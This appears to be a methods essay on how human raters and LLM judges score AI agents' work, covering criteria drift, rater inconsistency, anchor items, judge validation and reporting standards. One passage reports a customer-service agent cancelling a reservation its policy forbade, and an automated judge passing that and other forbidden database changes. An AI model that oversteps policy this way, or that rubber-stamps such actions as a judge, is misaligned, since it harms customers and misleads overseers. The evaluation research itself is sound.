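Shankar and colleagues built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. EvalGen proposes criteria, the developer edits them and marks some outputs good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks. Nine practitioners who had built language model products each tried it for up to 40 minutes. They used it to evaluate GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers on a task that involved naming up to three well-known entities in each of 100 tweets, leaving out hashtags.

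Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two of them began with the rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

Grading also revealed that participants interpreted the same written criterion differently. All of them had a rule against hashtags. One thought "Nike" should not appear at all if the tweet said "#Nike", while another wanted "Nike" kept without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the hash character and so suited only the second participant.

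One participant twice marked an output as bad without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier marks. This is a problem for measuring reliability by asking raters to repeat their verdicts, because a rater who sticks to an old rule out of habit will look very reliable even though the verdicts no longer match their opinion of the work.

### Do criteria ever settle?

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before people have judged the outputs. They doubt that participants would have settled on criteria after an hour or two, because participants had changed their criteria to fit the outputs in front of them, and new outputs could always prompt new changes. They compare this to courts, where standards are never fully settled because new cases keep arriving.

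Criteria drift affected five of the study's nine participants, which shows that it happens but not whether it ever stops. The 95% interval for the share of practitioners affected is wide, from about 21% to 86%. The participants may not be typical, because they had answered a Twitter post about this problem, and some stopped after grading ten outputs. Anyone who writes criteria in a few minutes for an unfamiliar task will probably need to revise them. To test whether the revisions become less frequent, a study would need to count them over several hundred outputs.

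The argument is also stronger for new outputs than for a fixed set. A rater who has seen every deliverable in a set can settle on criteria that cover its faults, but a later agent may fail in new ways.

A 2025 follow-up, *MetricMate* by Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues, found the same early revisions. Six people had 20 minutes each to write criteria for a hospital's patient-intake chatbot while reading 50 of its exchanges, and they added criteria when the existing ones didn't cover what they saw. They also disagreed: one thought the chatbot shouldn't waste time saying it was sorry a patient felt unwell, while two counted such remarks as empathy. The sessions were even shorter than EvalGen's, so they also don't show whether criteria eventually stop changing. Two 2026 papers build on the finding that criteria change during grading but add no evidence for it. *Who's Keeping Score?* presents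 a tool that derives scoring criteria from the outputs, and *RubricCraft*, which audits the criteria given to automated judges, calls EvalGen its closest precedent.

The best evidence that grading criteria can become stable enough to use comes from *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026). The team wrote standards for judging how AI models report the news, revised them on concrete examples until outside experts could apply them consistently, and then stopped changing them. Two experts who had not helped write the standards sorted cited sources into six types. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.82 on one set of items and 0.83 on a second set that the team had held back. Agreement on whether a source was state-controlled fell from 0.93 to 0.69, but the second set contained few state-controlled sources, so the lower figure is imprecise.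 Classifying a source is also a much narrower judgment than deciding whether a client would accept a video.

### Four reasons verdicts change

Strictly speaking, criteria drift means that raters refine a vague standard as they grade. Three other changes can have the same effect on a pass rate, and each needs a different check.

| What changes | How to detect it |
|---|---|
| Raters refine a vague standard | They can state the new rule, and want to change earlier verdicts |
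| Raters tire or relax during a session | Verdicts depend on an item's place in a randomly ordered queue |
| New raters replace old ones | Old and new raters give different verdicts on the same work |
| The profession changes what it accepts | The same raters judge old work differently years later, without seeing their first verdicts |

Graders may tire or relax their standards as they work. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) followed people who had each labelled 200 pictures in one sitting. One person was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then got sharply worse. The researchers chose this person from 2,571 because of that pattern, so the case shows that such a decline can happen but not how often it does. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), annotators' median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9 over the project,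 and their runs of identical labels grew longer. But they worked about as fast on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on, so speed alone is a poor sign of carelessness. METR found no such change among its maintainers when a problem came up again.

Annotators can be inconsistent without drifting toward stricter or more lenient grading. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives the example of an annotator who scored the same chatbot reply 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. If such changes go in both directions equally often, they make individual verdicts unreliable but largely cancel out in an average.

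*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of an overused turn of phrase in research papers, shows how to distinguish random inconsistency from a change in standard. The researchers hid 80 repeats among the passages each of two annotators labelled. The first annotator gave the same label both times for 61 of the 80, and the second for 67. The first annotator's changes were balanced, with three labels changing to "annoying" and four changing from it. But the second annotator called 5.6% of passages from 2026 papers annoying in one batch and 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, which suggests a change between sessions rather than gradual fatigue. Because the passages came in random order, the shift affected all groups of papers alike, so comparisons between groups were more reliable than the rates themselves.

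The share of faulty work a rater sees can also move their threshold. In experiments by Levari and colleagues, people asked to pick out blue dots called more purple dots blue as blue dots became rare. If raters treat faults the same way, they will reject more borderline work as agents improve, which will hide some of the improvement. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) looked for this effect in 25 novices and 21 medical professionals who judged whether blood cells were cancerous. When the share of cancerous cells fell from 50% to 20%, neither group changed its threshold significantly unless it got feedback.

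With feedback after every cell, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell cancerous. *How one block of trials influences the next* found a similar pattern with pictures of skin lesions, and the reluctance lasted into the next block. Training raters with feedback on mostly good work may therefore make them reluctant to report faults later. It is unclear whether acceptance judgments made without feedback are at risk. Lyu and colleagues warn that their result may not extend to tasks without a clear reference standard, and earlier experiments found the widening most reliably in such tasks.

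Replacing a single rater can change a rate more than years of gradual drift. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), two returning annotators found stigma in 30.0% and 24.7% of items, and a new one found it in 66.7%. Including the new annotator raised the average from 27% to 40%.

Regraded prostate biopsies suggest that a profession's grading standard can change over time. The Gleason score rates how dangerous a prostate cancer looks under the microscope, and a score of 6 indicates low risk. *Low-risk prostate lesions*, an evidence review, found four studies in which pathologists reread old slides without seeing the original scores. In all four, they raised far more scores than they lowered. One pathologist reread 454 biopsies originally scored 6, raising 171 and lowering 22. But that pathologist may simply have been stricter than the original ones.

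Another of the four studies avoids this problem because two pathologists reread their own cases from about ten years earlier. Of 38 specimens, they moved ten to a higher category and two to a lower one. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. They reread the cases in 2000, before the profession widened its definition of a more serious tissue pattern in 2005 and again in 2014, so their own standard had probably changed before the written one did.

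### What a moving bar does to a trend

Suppose the quality of an agent's deliverables is normally distributed, and the raters' bar is half a standard deviation above the agent's average. The agent passes 31% of the time. A new version that is 0.3 standard deviations better passes 42% of the time. If the bar also rises by 0.3, the new version passes only 31% of the time, and the results show no improvement. If the agent stays the same and the bar falls by 0.3, the pass rate rises to 42%.

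As with rater severity, a change in the graders' standard affects scores near 50% the most. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Near that score, each shift of a tenth of a standard deviation in the graders' standard changes the score by about four percentage points.

By the same arithmetic, drift could explain small changes in Remote Labor Index scores more easily than large ones. A fall in the bar of 0.08 standard deviations would account for the whole rise from Claude Fable 5's 15.8% in July 2026 to Fable 5.1's 17.9% in November. The further rise to Fable 5.2's 41.3% would require a fall of 0.70 standard deviations.

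Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JoyFrontBench*, measured the effect of deliberately changing the passing standard. In their benchmark, agents build web applications, each with several core tasks. Each core task has a list of criteria, some of them mandatory, and passes if it meets all the mandatory criteria and a minimum share of the full list. The application succeeds if it runs and every core task passes. An automated judge decided whether each criterion was met, and the researchers then applied three different minimum shares to the work of five models on 30 problems.

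| Minimum share of criteria | Core tasks passed | Applications accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 82.9% | 58.2% |
| 0.80 | 79.4% | 50.9% |
| 0.90 | 76.3% | 44.9% |

The acceptance rate fell by 13.3 percentage points, which on the normal scale used above equals a rise of about 0.34 standard deviations in the acceptance threshold. This is slightly more than the rise that hid the improvement in the example.

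Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed one permitted failure from only about one core task in eight, but it lowered the acceptance rate by six points. Most core tasks have so few criteria that failing one puts them below 80%, so 86.6% of core tasks already had to meet every criterion at 0.80, compared with 99.1% at 0.90. Acceptance fell twice as far as the core-task pass rate because one failed core task fails the whole application. The gap between the best and worst models also widened, from 17.8 points at 0.75 to 21.1 at 0.90.

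Readers of JoyFrontBench can see the threshold and account for it, but a human rater's standard for "good enough" could shift just as much between two rounds without anyone recording it.

### Settling the standard before grading starts

The easiest remedy is to have raters grade a pilot set and discuss what they found before they finalize the rubric. The pilot should include work from several agents, since raters can't write criteria for faults they haven't seen. *Who's Keeping Score?* adds that scoring rules must account for every item, so raters need to ask what work with the same score has in common and what separates good work from bad.

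Piloting 24 Remote Labor Index projects with three raters each would take about 14 hours of grading, at 11.4 minutes per verdict. The evaluator then has to leave those projects out of the score or have other people grade them. A pilot also won't catch every change in the criteria. Two of EvalGen's users graded between five and ten outputs before choosing criteria, and Shankar and colleagues saw criteria revised even by people who had graded first.

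After the pilot, the evaluator can freeze the rubric and give it a version number. Qiao and colleagues froze theirs before any tested agent started work, and their scoring program rejects a rubric that doesn't match the version of the task. Versioning takes almost no effort, and it lets readers check whether two scores were based on the same written rules.

People's interpretation of a grading standard can change as they grade, even when its wording stays the same. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), raters graded chatbot answers in successive rounds. They mostly read the answers literally in the first round. In the second, they paid more attention to references and tended to trust answers with many sources without checking the quality of those sources. They became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate. Detecting this kind of change requires measuring the raters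 themselves.

### Anchor items

Anchor items are finished deliverables that raters judge again in every round, mixed in with new work. Since the anchors never change, any consistent change in their pass rate must come from the raters.

Suppose an old agent scored 30% last year and a new one scores 36% this year. Raters accepted 50% of the anchors last year but only 42% this year. The new agent scored 6 points higher even though the raters had become about 8 points stricter, so at last year's standard the gain would be closer to 14 points.

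Adding the two figures works only if the raters' new strictness lowers the agent's pass rate as much as the anchors' pass rate. On the normal scale, the bar rose by 0.20 standard deviations, and the corrected gain is 13.8 points. If the anchors had been easier, and their pass rate had fallen from 90% to 82%, the same 8-point drop would mean the bar had risen by 0.37 standard deviations, and the corrected gain would be about 20 points. Anchors should therefore have a pass rate close to the agents'. Corrupt files from 2025 would be useless as anchors, because raters will reject them whatever their standard.

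The correction also needs many anchors. If raters reject 14 of 100 anchors that they used to accept and accept 6 that they used to reject, the acceptance rate drops 8 points. That is about as many changed verdicts as the hidden repeats showed in the study of research papers. The 95% margin on the drop is about ±9 points, so it could be chance. With 400 anchors, the margin is about ±4. Collecting one verdict on each of 400 anchors would take 76 hours, more than half of the 137 hours needed to grade one agent on the whole Remote Labor Index.

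*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested anchors on automated judges, which their developers can change without notice. The current judge regularly rescored a fixed set of human-labeled items, and the system tracked the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels. It detected a switch to a newer judge model in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the product under test. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the system correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. Running an ordinary significance test after every new score, a common practice, gave a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed. Evaluators who use anchors to check human raters should test for drift once, at the end of a round, or use a test designed for repeated checks.

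Human raters can remember an anchor, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Evaluators can reduce this by hiding the anchors among new work, leaving months between rounds and replacing a few anchors each time, while keeping enough of them to link the rounds. Evaluators also need to reuse the same answers, not just the same tasks, to show that the raters have changed. Goldfarb and colleagues aim to keep 65% of their test prompts fixed so that they can compare models over time, but each new model gives new answers to those prompts.

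### Regrading old work

When the raters or rubric change, the most direct way to keep scores comparable is to have the current raters judge the old agent's deliverables together with the new agent's. Both scores then reflect the same standard, whatever caused it to change. The evaluator needs the old files and must pay for another full round of rating for each old agent. Regrading a random sample of projects costs less but gives a wider margin of error.

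Regraded scores reflect the new standard, and they may be lower partly because the old work was graded beside better work. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023) had listeners rate speech systems again in smaller groups that contained only the better ones. Compared with the full-range test, scores fell the most for systems near the bottom of a group. However, *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024) added a stronger speech system to a listening test and found that the order of the others didn't change. A system that appeared twice in that test under different labels scored 68.99 and 68.47. Regrading an old agent's work beside a new agent's is therefore safer for comparing the two than for restating the old agent's pass rate.

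### When a frozen rubric misses new faults

A fixed rubric makes scores comparable, but raters can't use it to penalise faults that nobody had seen when they wrote it. With a checklist from 2025, raters might check whether a bathroom render looks realistic and whether the 3D model opens. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture of a malformed model, which could have passed both checks.

Freezing a rubric can exaggerate a trend. Suppose an old agent passes 30% of tasks under the first version of a rubric and a new agent passes 50%. Raters then add a criterion for a fault that affects one in thirty of the old agent's accepted deliverables but one in five of the new agent's. The scores fall to 29% and 40%, and the gain shrinks from 20 points to 11. Although the frozen rubric was consistent, it overstated the improvement by 9 points, nearly half of the reported gain.

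Updating the rubric every round has the opposite problem. If raters add criteria only after studying the newest agent's failures, they make the test harder for that agent, so its score is no longer comparable with earlier ones.

An evaluator who revises the rubric can keep the old version for one more round and grade both agents under both versions. This takes much less time than two full rounds, since a rater who has already opened the files and studied the brief can give a second verdict quickly. Verdicts under the old version can be compared with earlier rounds, and those under the new one give a better estimate of how much of the work a client would accept today. To learn when the rubric needs revising, the evaluator can ask raters to record any serious fault it doesn't cover, without letting that fault affect their verdict under the old version.

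## Human labels as the test of automated judges

Human grading is slow, so many evaluators leave most of it to an automated judge, usually a language model. To check the judge, they compare its verdicts with human labels on a sample of the same work. Errors in those labels distort the judge's measured accuracy. If evaluators then adjust the judge until it matches the labels, it will reproduce the same errors across the whole evaluation.

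### A judge that agrees with itself

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared automated judges with human labels on tau2-bench, a customer service benchmark. An agent talks to a simulated airline or retail customer, reads and changes records in a database, and has to follow the company's written policy. Im ran two models on 90 tasks, three times under each of four sets of safeguards, for a total of 2,160 episodes.

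The benchmark's scoring compares the final database and the agent's actions with a stored correct answer. Im also had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, read each conversation and the log of the agent's actions and return a pass or a fail. Im gave this judge neither the correct answer nor the policy. Companies that serve real customers usually have no stored answers, so they can't use the benchmark's method.

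The judge graded every episode twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it matched the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 of the 1,153 that the benchmark passed.

These counts mean that the judge passed 95.6% of episodes. Passing every episode would have matched the benchmark 53.4% of the time, less than three points below the judge's actual agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, works out to 0.07 between the judge and the benchmark. It is about 0.82 between the judge's own two verdicts, so the judge's consistency isn't just a result of passing nearly everything.

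The judge's verdicts are reliable but not valid. They consistently track some feature of the conversations that has little to do with whether the agent did the right thing. In one episode, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the policy doesn't allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, the conversation ends politely, and the judge passes the episode. Rerunning the judge, or taking a majority vote over many runs, would produce the same mistake.

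In 11 of the 120 episodes that people labelled, the agent had changed the database when it should have refused. The judge passed all 11. Im had shortened long transcripts to save space, but the judge still passed 10 of the 11 when given the full text. The table shows the results when Im added the policy document or used a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Judge, with full transcripts | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
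|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |

Giving Sol the policy made it stricter but no better at telling good episodes from bad. It would have appeared perfect if tested only on forbidden changes.

Im also tried a simple rule that needs no language model. It fails an episode if the agent changed the database when the task called for no change, or made no change when the task called for one. The rule necessarily caught all 11 forbidden changes, because Im counted an episode among them only if the task called for no change and the agent made one. A fairer comparison uses all 53 episodes in which people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. The rule caught 24 of them, Sol without the policy caught 34, and GPT-4.1 mini caught 6.

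### How good were the labels?

Two annotators labelled the 120 episodes separately, without seeing the model's name, the safeguards, the automated verdicts or the stored answer. They judged whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone, which Im calls commitment correctness.

| Question | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
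|---|---|---|
| Task correctness | 84.2% | 0.69 |
| Policy compliance, first round | 65.0% | 0.32 |
| Policy compliance, after a meeting | 74.2% | 0.31 |
| Commitment correctness | 75.0% | 0.48 |

After the first round, the annotators met to align their criteria for policy compliance. They decided to judge the situation at the end of the conversation, so a violation that the agent had corrected no longer counted. They then relabelled all 120 episodes separately. Raw agreement rose by nine points, but kappa did not change, because both annotators now answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 49% to 63%. The meeting made their answers more alike, but there is little sign that it helped them identify the same violations.

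They settled the remaining disagreements, 80 labels in 62 episodes, by discussion. GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts matched the final labels for task correctness in 58.4% of episodes, after Im weighted the sample to represent all 2,160. Answering "correct" every time would have matched the labels in 56.8% of episodes.

Noisy labels can't explain a result that poor. If the annotators erred independently and equally often, 84.2% agreement implies each was wrong about 8.6% of the time. A perfect judge would then match even a single annotator's labels in 91% of episodes. The policy labels are much less useful for testing judges. None of the four automatic methods in the main comparison did better than answering "compliant" every time, which matched 68.8% of the labels, and Im doesn't rank the methods on policy compliance.

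The study's main weakness is that its two annotators were Im and a colleague, a product manager who had taken no part in designing the study. They couldn't see the automated verdicts, so they couldn't directly favour one method, but colleagues may share assumptions about good customer service that other people would reject. During their final discussion, they also added a rule that the agent must still carry out a request if the customer confirms it and then leaves, which affected seven episodes. Im repeated the analysis using only labels on which the annotators had agreed independently, and the main results held. This is good evidence that the final discussion didn't produce the results, but it doesn't rule out an effect from assumptions the two shared from the start.

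The benchmark's scoring is also imperfect, since it matched the human labels for task correctness in 81.8% of episodes. The sample of 11 forbidden changes is small too. If the judge passes all 11, its true rate of passing such episodes could be as low as about 72%, which would still be far too high for a company that relied on it.

### Is human agreement a ceiling?

For GDPval, OpenAI trained an automated grader to choose between deliverables as its experts do. The grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed 70.8% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the grader as "only 5%" below the experts. People often say that a judge can't be expected to agree with humans more than humans agree with each other, and these results seem to invite that reading. If 70.8% were the ceiling, the grader would have reached 93% of it.

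The claim is wrong in general. When two experts disagree, either of them may have made the mistake, so their agreement suffers from both people's errors. A perfect judge's agreement with an expert suffers only from that expert's errors. Suppose each expert errs independently with probability *e* and the judge with probability *j*. The judge then agrees with one expert with probability

1 − *e* − *j* + 2*ej*

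When *j* equals *e*, this is the earlier formula for agreement between two raters.

If experts err about 18% of the time, two experts agree with each other about 71% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with one expert about 82% of the time, and a judge that erred 10% of the time would agree about 76% of the time. A judge as accurate as one expert would therefore match the rate of human agreement, and a more accurate judge can exceed it.

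The formula gives the grader an error rate of about 26%, using the 17.8% expert error rate already calculated for GDPval. The five-point gap in agreement looks more serious in these terms, because the grader makes nearly one and a half times as many errors as an expert. The grader's agreement with experts is also about 16 points below the 82% that a perfect judge would reach.

The 26% depends on the same strong assumptions as the 17.8%: one deliverable is better, errors are independent and equally common on every comparison, and there are no ties. It also assumes that the grader's errors are unrelated to the experts'. The agreement figures exclude 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader often couldn't grade them or was unlikely to do so reliably. It had no internet access, could run only Python, and handled sounds other than speech poorly. The grader's error rate on all 220 tasks could therefore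 be higher.

Even when there is no right answer, a judge can agree with experts more often than experts agree with each other. Let *p* be the share of experts who would prefer the agent's deliverable in a particular comparison. Two random experts agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². A judge that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with a random expert with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. If 70% of experts prefer one deliverable, two experts agree 58% of the time, but this judge agrees with an expert 70% of the time, which is the highest rate any judge can reach in that comparison.

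The common claim is correct if experts are unanimous or evenly split on every comparison, because only then are the two quantities equal. If GDPval's experts were unanimous on 41.6% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest, their agreement would be 70.8% and no judge could exceed it. The grader's 65.7% would mean it contradicted the experts on about 12% of the unanimous comparisons, and nobody could say how well it did on the others. Real comparisons probably fall in between, so 26% is better read as an illustration than a measurement.

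Errors that experts share are a worse problem, because a judge that repeats them agrees with experts more often. Suppose all experts make the same mistake on 10% of comparisons and err independently on the rest, at a rate that keeps agreement between experts at 70.8%. A perfect judge would agree with an expert 71.7% of the time. A judge that repeated the shared mistakes but was otherwise perfect would agree 81.7% of the time, so an evaluator choosing between the two by agreement would pick the worse judge.

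The grader's errors also seem to differ between models. It runs on GPT-5 and agreed less with the experts when grading work from capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. Someone who used the grader to compare GPT-5 with Claude could rank them wrongly even if the grader's average agreement with experts were high.

### Why one judge reaches 97% and another 77%

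Two projects from 2026 report very different levels of agreement between a language model judge and people. *CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training agents to use desktop software with both the mouse and typed commands. Its judge scores each run from 0 to 1 using screenshots and a log of the agent's actions, and a score of 0.75 or more counts as a pass. The judge's pass or fail decisions matched human labels 97.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.94.

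*PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou et al., 2026) tests whether coding agents can satisfy a particular kind of user as well as produce working code. A simulated first-time contributor, for instance, wants the agent to keep its changes separate from existing work and explain the repair. An automated judge decides whether the agent met each requirement, failed to meet it, or left too little evidence to tell. Experts gave the same answer as the judge 71.0% of the time. On the simpler question of whether to accept or reject, they agreed with the judge 77.2% of the time.

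Part of the difference comes from the tasks. In one CUA-Universe task, the agent has to correct a video's rotation and open a panel in the media player VLC, and anyone can see whether it has done so. Shi and colleagues also had another agent try each task first, and revised or discarded those that were ambiguous or impossible. It is harder to judge whether an explanation is good enough for a student, or whether a summary tells a manager who doesn't read code what they need to know.

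Even with clear tasks, the 97.0% agreement depends on which runs count as acceptable. Three annotators, who didn't see the judge's scores, labelled 480 runs that the judge had passed and 480 that it had failed. They called each run a full success, a partial success or a failure, and Shi and colleagues counted only full successes as acceptable. Of the 480 runs that the judge had failed, 25 were full successes, 406 were partial successes and 49 were failures. If partial successes had also counted as acceptable, the judge would have been wrong about 431 of these runs, and agreement across the sample would have fallen from 97% to 55%. Lowering the judge's pass mark would probably recover some of that agreement. But both figures come from the same labels, so an evaluator who reuses this judge needs to know whether it was matched to a standard that accepts partial successes.

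The samples also differ. Shi and colleagues labelled finished runs, 60 for each of 16 applications, and weighted the results by how often the judge passes runs in each application. The weighting made little difference because the judge passes about half of the runs. Wang and colleagues also weighted their sample, 148 judgments drawn from about 15,100, but 126 of these came from the middle of a session, when the judge was deciding what the simulated user should say next, and only 22 were final verdicts. The 77.2% therefore mostly measures interim decisions, and the final verdicts that determine an agent's score could be better or worse.

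Unlike Im's judge, which was far too lenient, PersonaCodeBench's is too strict. When it marked a requirement as met, the experts agreed 89.2% of the time, but it marked as met only 74.5% of the requirements that the experts thought the agent had met. Together with the overall agreement, these figures imply that the judge accepted about 55% of cases and the experts about 66%.

The judge is also less consistent. In one part of the benchmark, it voted three times on the same evidence, and its votes split in 9 of 36 decisions about one agent and 6 of 73 about another. More votes might help this judge a little, since some of its errors vary from one vote to the next, but they would do almost nothing for Im's judge.

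How people settle their disagreements affects the judge's score too. In PersonaCodeBench, two software engineers labelled each case and a separate process resolved their differences. If that removed some individual mistakes, the final labels are more accurate than one person's verdict, and a judge can agree with them more often without being any better. For example, with a 26% error rate, GDPval's grader agrees with single experts 65.7% of the time, but under the same assumptions it would agree with a majority of three experts about 70% of the time. Experts agree with each other 70.8% of the time, so someone comparing those last two figures could wrongly conclude that the grader was as good as an expert.

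Neither project reports how often its annotators agreed before settling on a label. Without that figure, it is hard to tell how much of PersonaCodeBench's 23% disagreement comes from the judge and how much from unclear requirements.

Both projects hid the judge's verdicts from the annotators, so the verdicts couldn't influence their labels. The University of New Hampshire blog post *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes a common alternative, in which people see the judge's score first and correct it if they disagree. It cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually went along with it, even when it was wrong. Suppose a judge errs 26% of the time and reviewers correct only half of its errors. Its error rate measured against their labels would be 13%, and a judge adjusted to fit those labels would still make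 the errors the reviewers missed.

### Correcting many verdicts with a few labels

An evaluator can use an imperfect automated judge to estimate how often people would accept an agent's work. The evaluator measures the judge's average error on a random subset that people have also labeled, then subtracts that error from the judge's overall acceptance rate. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

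Suppose a judge passes 62% of an agent's deliverables. People then grade a random subset and accept 48% of it, while the judge passes 60% of the same subset. The judge is 12 points too lenient there, so the estimate for all the work is

62% − (60% − 48%) = 50%

The same sum can be written as 48% + (62% − 60%). In this form, the evaluator starts from the human acceptance rate and uses the judge only to adjust for luck in the choice of subset. The judge passed 60% of the subset and 62% of the whole set, which suggests that the subset was slightly worse than average.

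How much this helps depends on how often the judge and the people disagree about individual deliverables. Suppose people grade 200 deliverables and the judge also grades 2,000 others. In the graded subset, the judge passes 14% that people reject and fails 2% that people accept. The standard error of the estimate is then

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 2,000 + (0.16 − 0.12²) / 200) = 2.9 percentage points

The first term is the uncertainty in the judge's overall pass rate, and the second is the uncertainty in the correction. With the 200 human verdicts alone, the standard error would be 3.5 points, and the evaluator would need about 295 human verdicts to reduce it to 2.9 points. The judge's uncorrected pass rate of 62% has a standard error of only 1.1 points, but it is 12 points too high.

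A poor judge can make the estimate worse. In this example, if the judge and the people disagreed on more than about 24% of deliverables, the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge. A safer version gives the judge's adjustment a weight between 0 and 1:

human rate + weight × (judge's overall rate − judge's rate on the subset)

With the numbers above, the best weight is about 0.65. The estimate becomes 49.3% and its standard error falls to 2.6 points. For a useless judge, the best weight is close to zero, so the estimate stays close to the human rate.

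If automated verdicts are free and unlimited, the share of human labels this method saves equals the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. The table applies this formula to the three judges. For Im's judge, it uses the benchmark's scoring in place of human labels, because the published counts cover all 2,160 episodes.

| Judge | Correlation (calculated or reported) | Labels saved (calculated) |
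|---|---|---|
| Im, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.15 | 2% |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.54 | 29% |
| Shi and colleagues | 0.94 | 88% |

Although Im's judge is 98.2% consistent, an evaluator using it would have to collect nearly as many human labels as one with no judge. Even the best judge in the table reduces the number of labels needed only for the standard it was matched to.

The method works only if the labelled subset is a random sample of the work being evaluated, or if the evaluator weights it to represent that work. Labelling only the deliverables that the judge passed would reveal its false acceptances but none of its false rejections. The evaluator also needs a separate subset for each agent, because a judge may be more lenient towards some agents than others, as GDPval's grader may have been towards OpenAI's models. Labelling 200 deliverables for each of 20 agents would take 4,000 human verdicts,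 which would cancel much of the saving from using an automated judge.

The method estimates the human acceptance rate, including any errors the raters make. If raters accept 95% of good work and 20% of bad work, an estimated acceptance rate of 50% means that only 40% of the work is good. Collecting more automated verdicts or more labels from the same raters won't remove this gap.

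## How to report a score that rests on human acceptance

Readers can correct a pass rate for rater error only if they know how the same raters judged work of known quality. Few evaluators publish this information, which is one of eight items that together let an outsider interpret an acceptance rate.

Published standards already cover much of the list. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies, sets a minimum and a full-credit level for each item on human grading. It was written for chemical and biological evaluations, but its grading items would suit any subject. Wei and colleagues supply a checklist for human baselines. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) calls for agreement between raters to be a required field in evaluation reports. Two papers on automated judges, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge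 Evaluations* and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, provide statistics that work equally well for human raters. The last column of the table is a proposal that goes beyond these sources.

| Item | Published recommendation | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| Question and pass mark | Describe the grading instructions (STREAM) | Print the exact wording |
| Raters and blinding | Give raters' qualifications, number, recruitment and training, and state whether grading was blind (STREAM) | Ask raters to guess who made the work, and report how often they were right |
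| Votes | Give the number of raters per item and the rule for settling disagreements (STREAM) | Publish every vote, with a code for the rater |
| Agreement | Report a suitable statistic (STREAM, Caban) | Print each rater's acceptance rate beside it |
| Human baseline | Describe the people, their recruitment and their conditions (STREAM, Wei and colleagues) | Have the same raters judge human work, unlabelled and mixed in with the agent's |
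| Raw and corrected scores | Correct an automated judge's score with human labels (*How to Correctly Report*) | Correct human raters' scores with professional work and deliberately flawed work |
| Interval | Resample tasks and calibration items (*Bias and Uncertainty*) | Resample raters too |
| Drift | No item in STREAM's checklist | Use anchor items, or compare early and late verdicts |

The exact question reviewers are asked matters because small changes to it can change the score. Maintainers in METR's study would merge 68% of the human code changes but rated about 85% of them at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. A report that mentions only "maintainer approval" could be referring to either figure.

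Raters in a study described as "blind" may still be able to tell which work came from AI. OpenAI removed model names from GDPval's files, but the writing style could still identify some models. Evaluators can test the blinding by asking raters to guess whether a person or an AI produced each piece of work. If half the work comes from people and raters guess correctly about half the time, the blinding worked. Evaluators should collect these guesses after the last verdict, because asking earlier would encourage raters to look for signs of AI.

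Publishing the votes keeps disputed work visible. STREAM's model answer for this item describes three graders who discuss their disagreements and drop the 7% of responses on which they can't agree. Suppose an evaluator does this with 100 deliverables, and raters accept 40 of the remaining 93. The score is 43%, but if the seven disputed deliverables were included, it could be from 40% to 47%. The dropped work is also the hardest to judge, so dropping it makes the raters look more consistent than they were.

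An evaluator can meet STREAM's minimum for reporting agreement between raters by stating that agreement was high. The Remote Labor Index's 94.4% would qualify, but raters who accepted work at random could have agreed as often if they rejected nearly all of it. Reporting the raters' acceptance rates alongside the agreement figure would let readers calculate how much agreement to expect by chance.

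### A worked report

All the figures in this example are invented. An evaluator has an agent attempt 200 tasks and adds 60 deliverables by professionals and 40 that the evaluator deliberately spoiled, for instance by changing a total or removing a required page. One of four raters judges each deliverable. Each rater sees 50 deliverables from the agent, 15 from professionals and 10 spoiled ones, unlabelled and in random order.

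| Work | Deliverables | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 200 | 82 | 41% |
| Professionals | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| Deliberately flawed | 40 | 2 | 5% |

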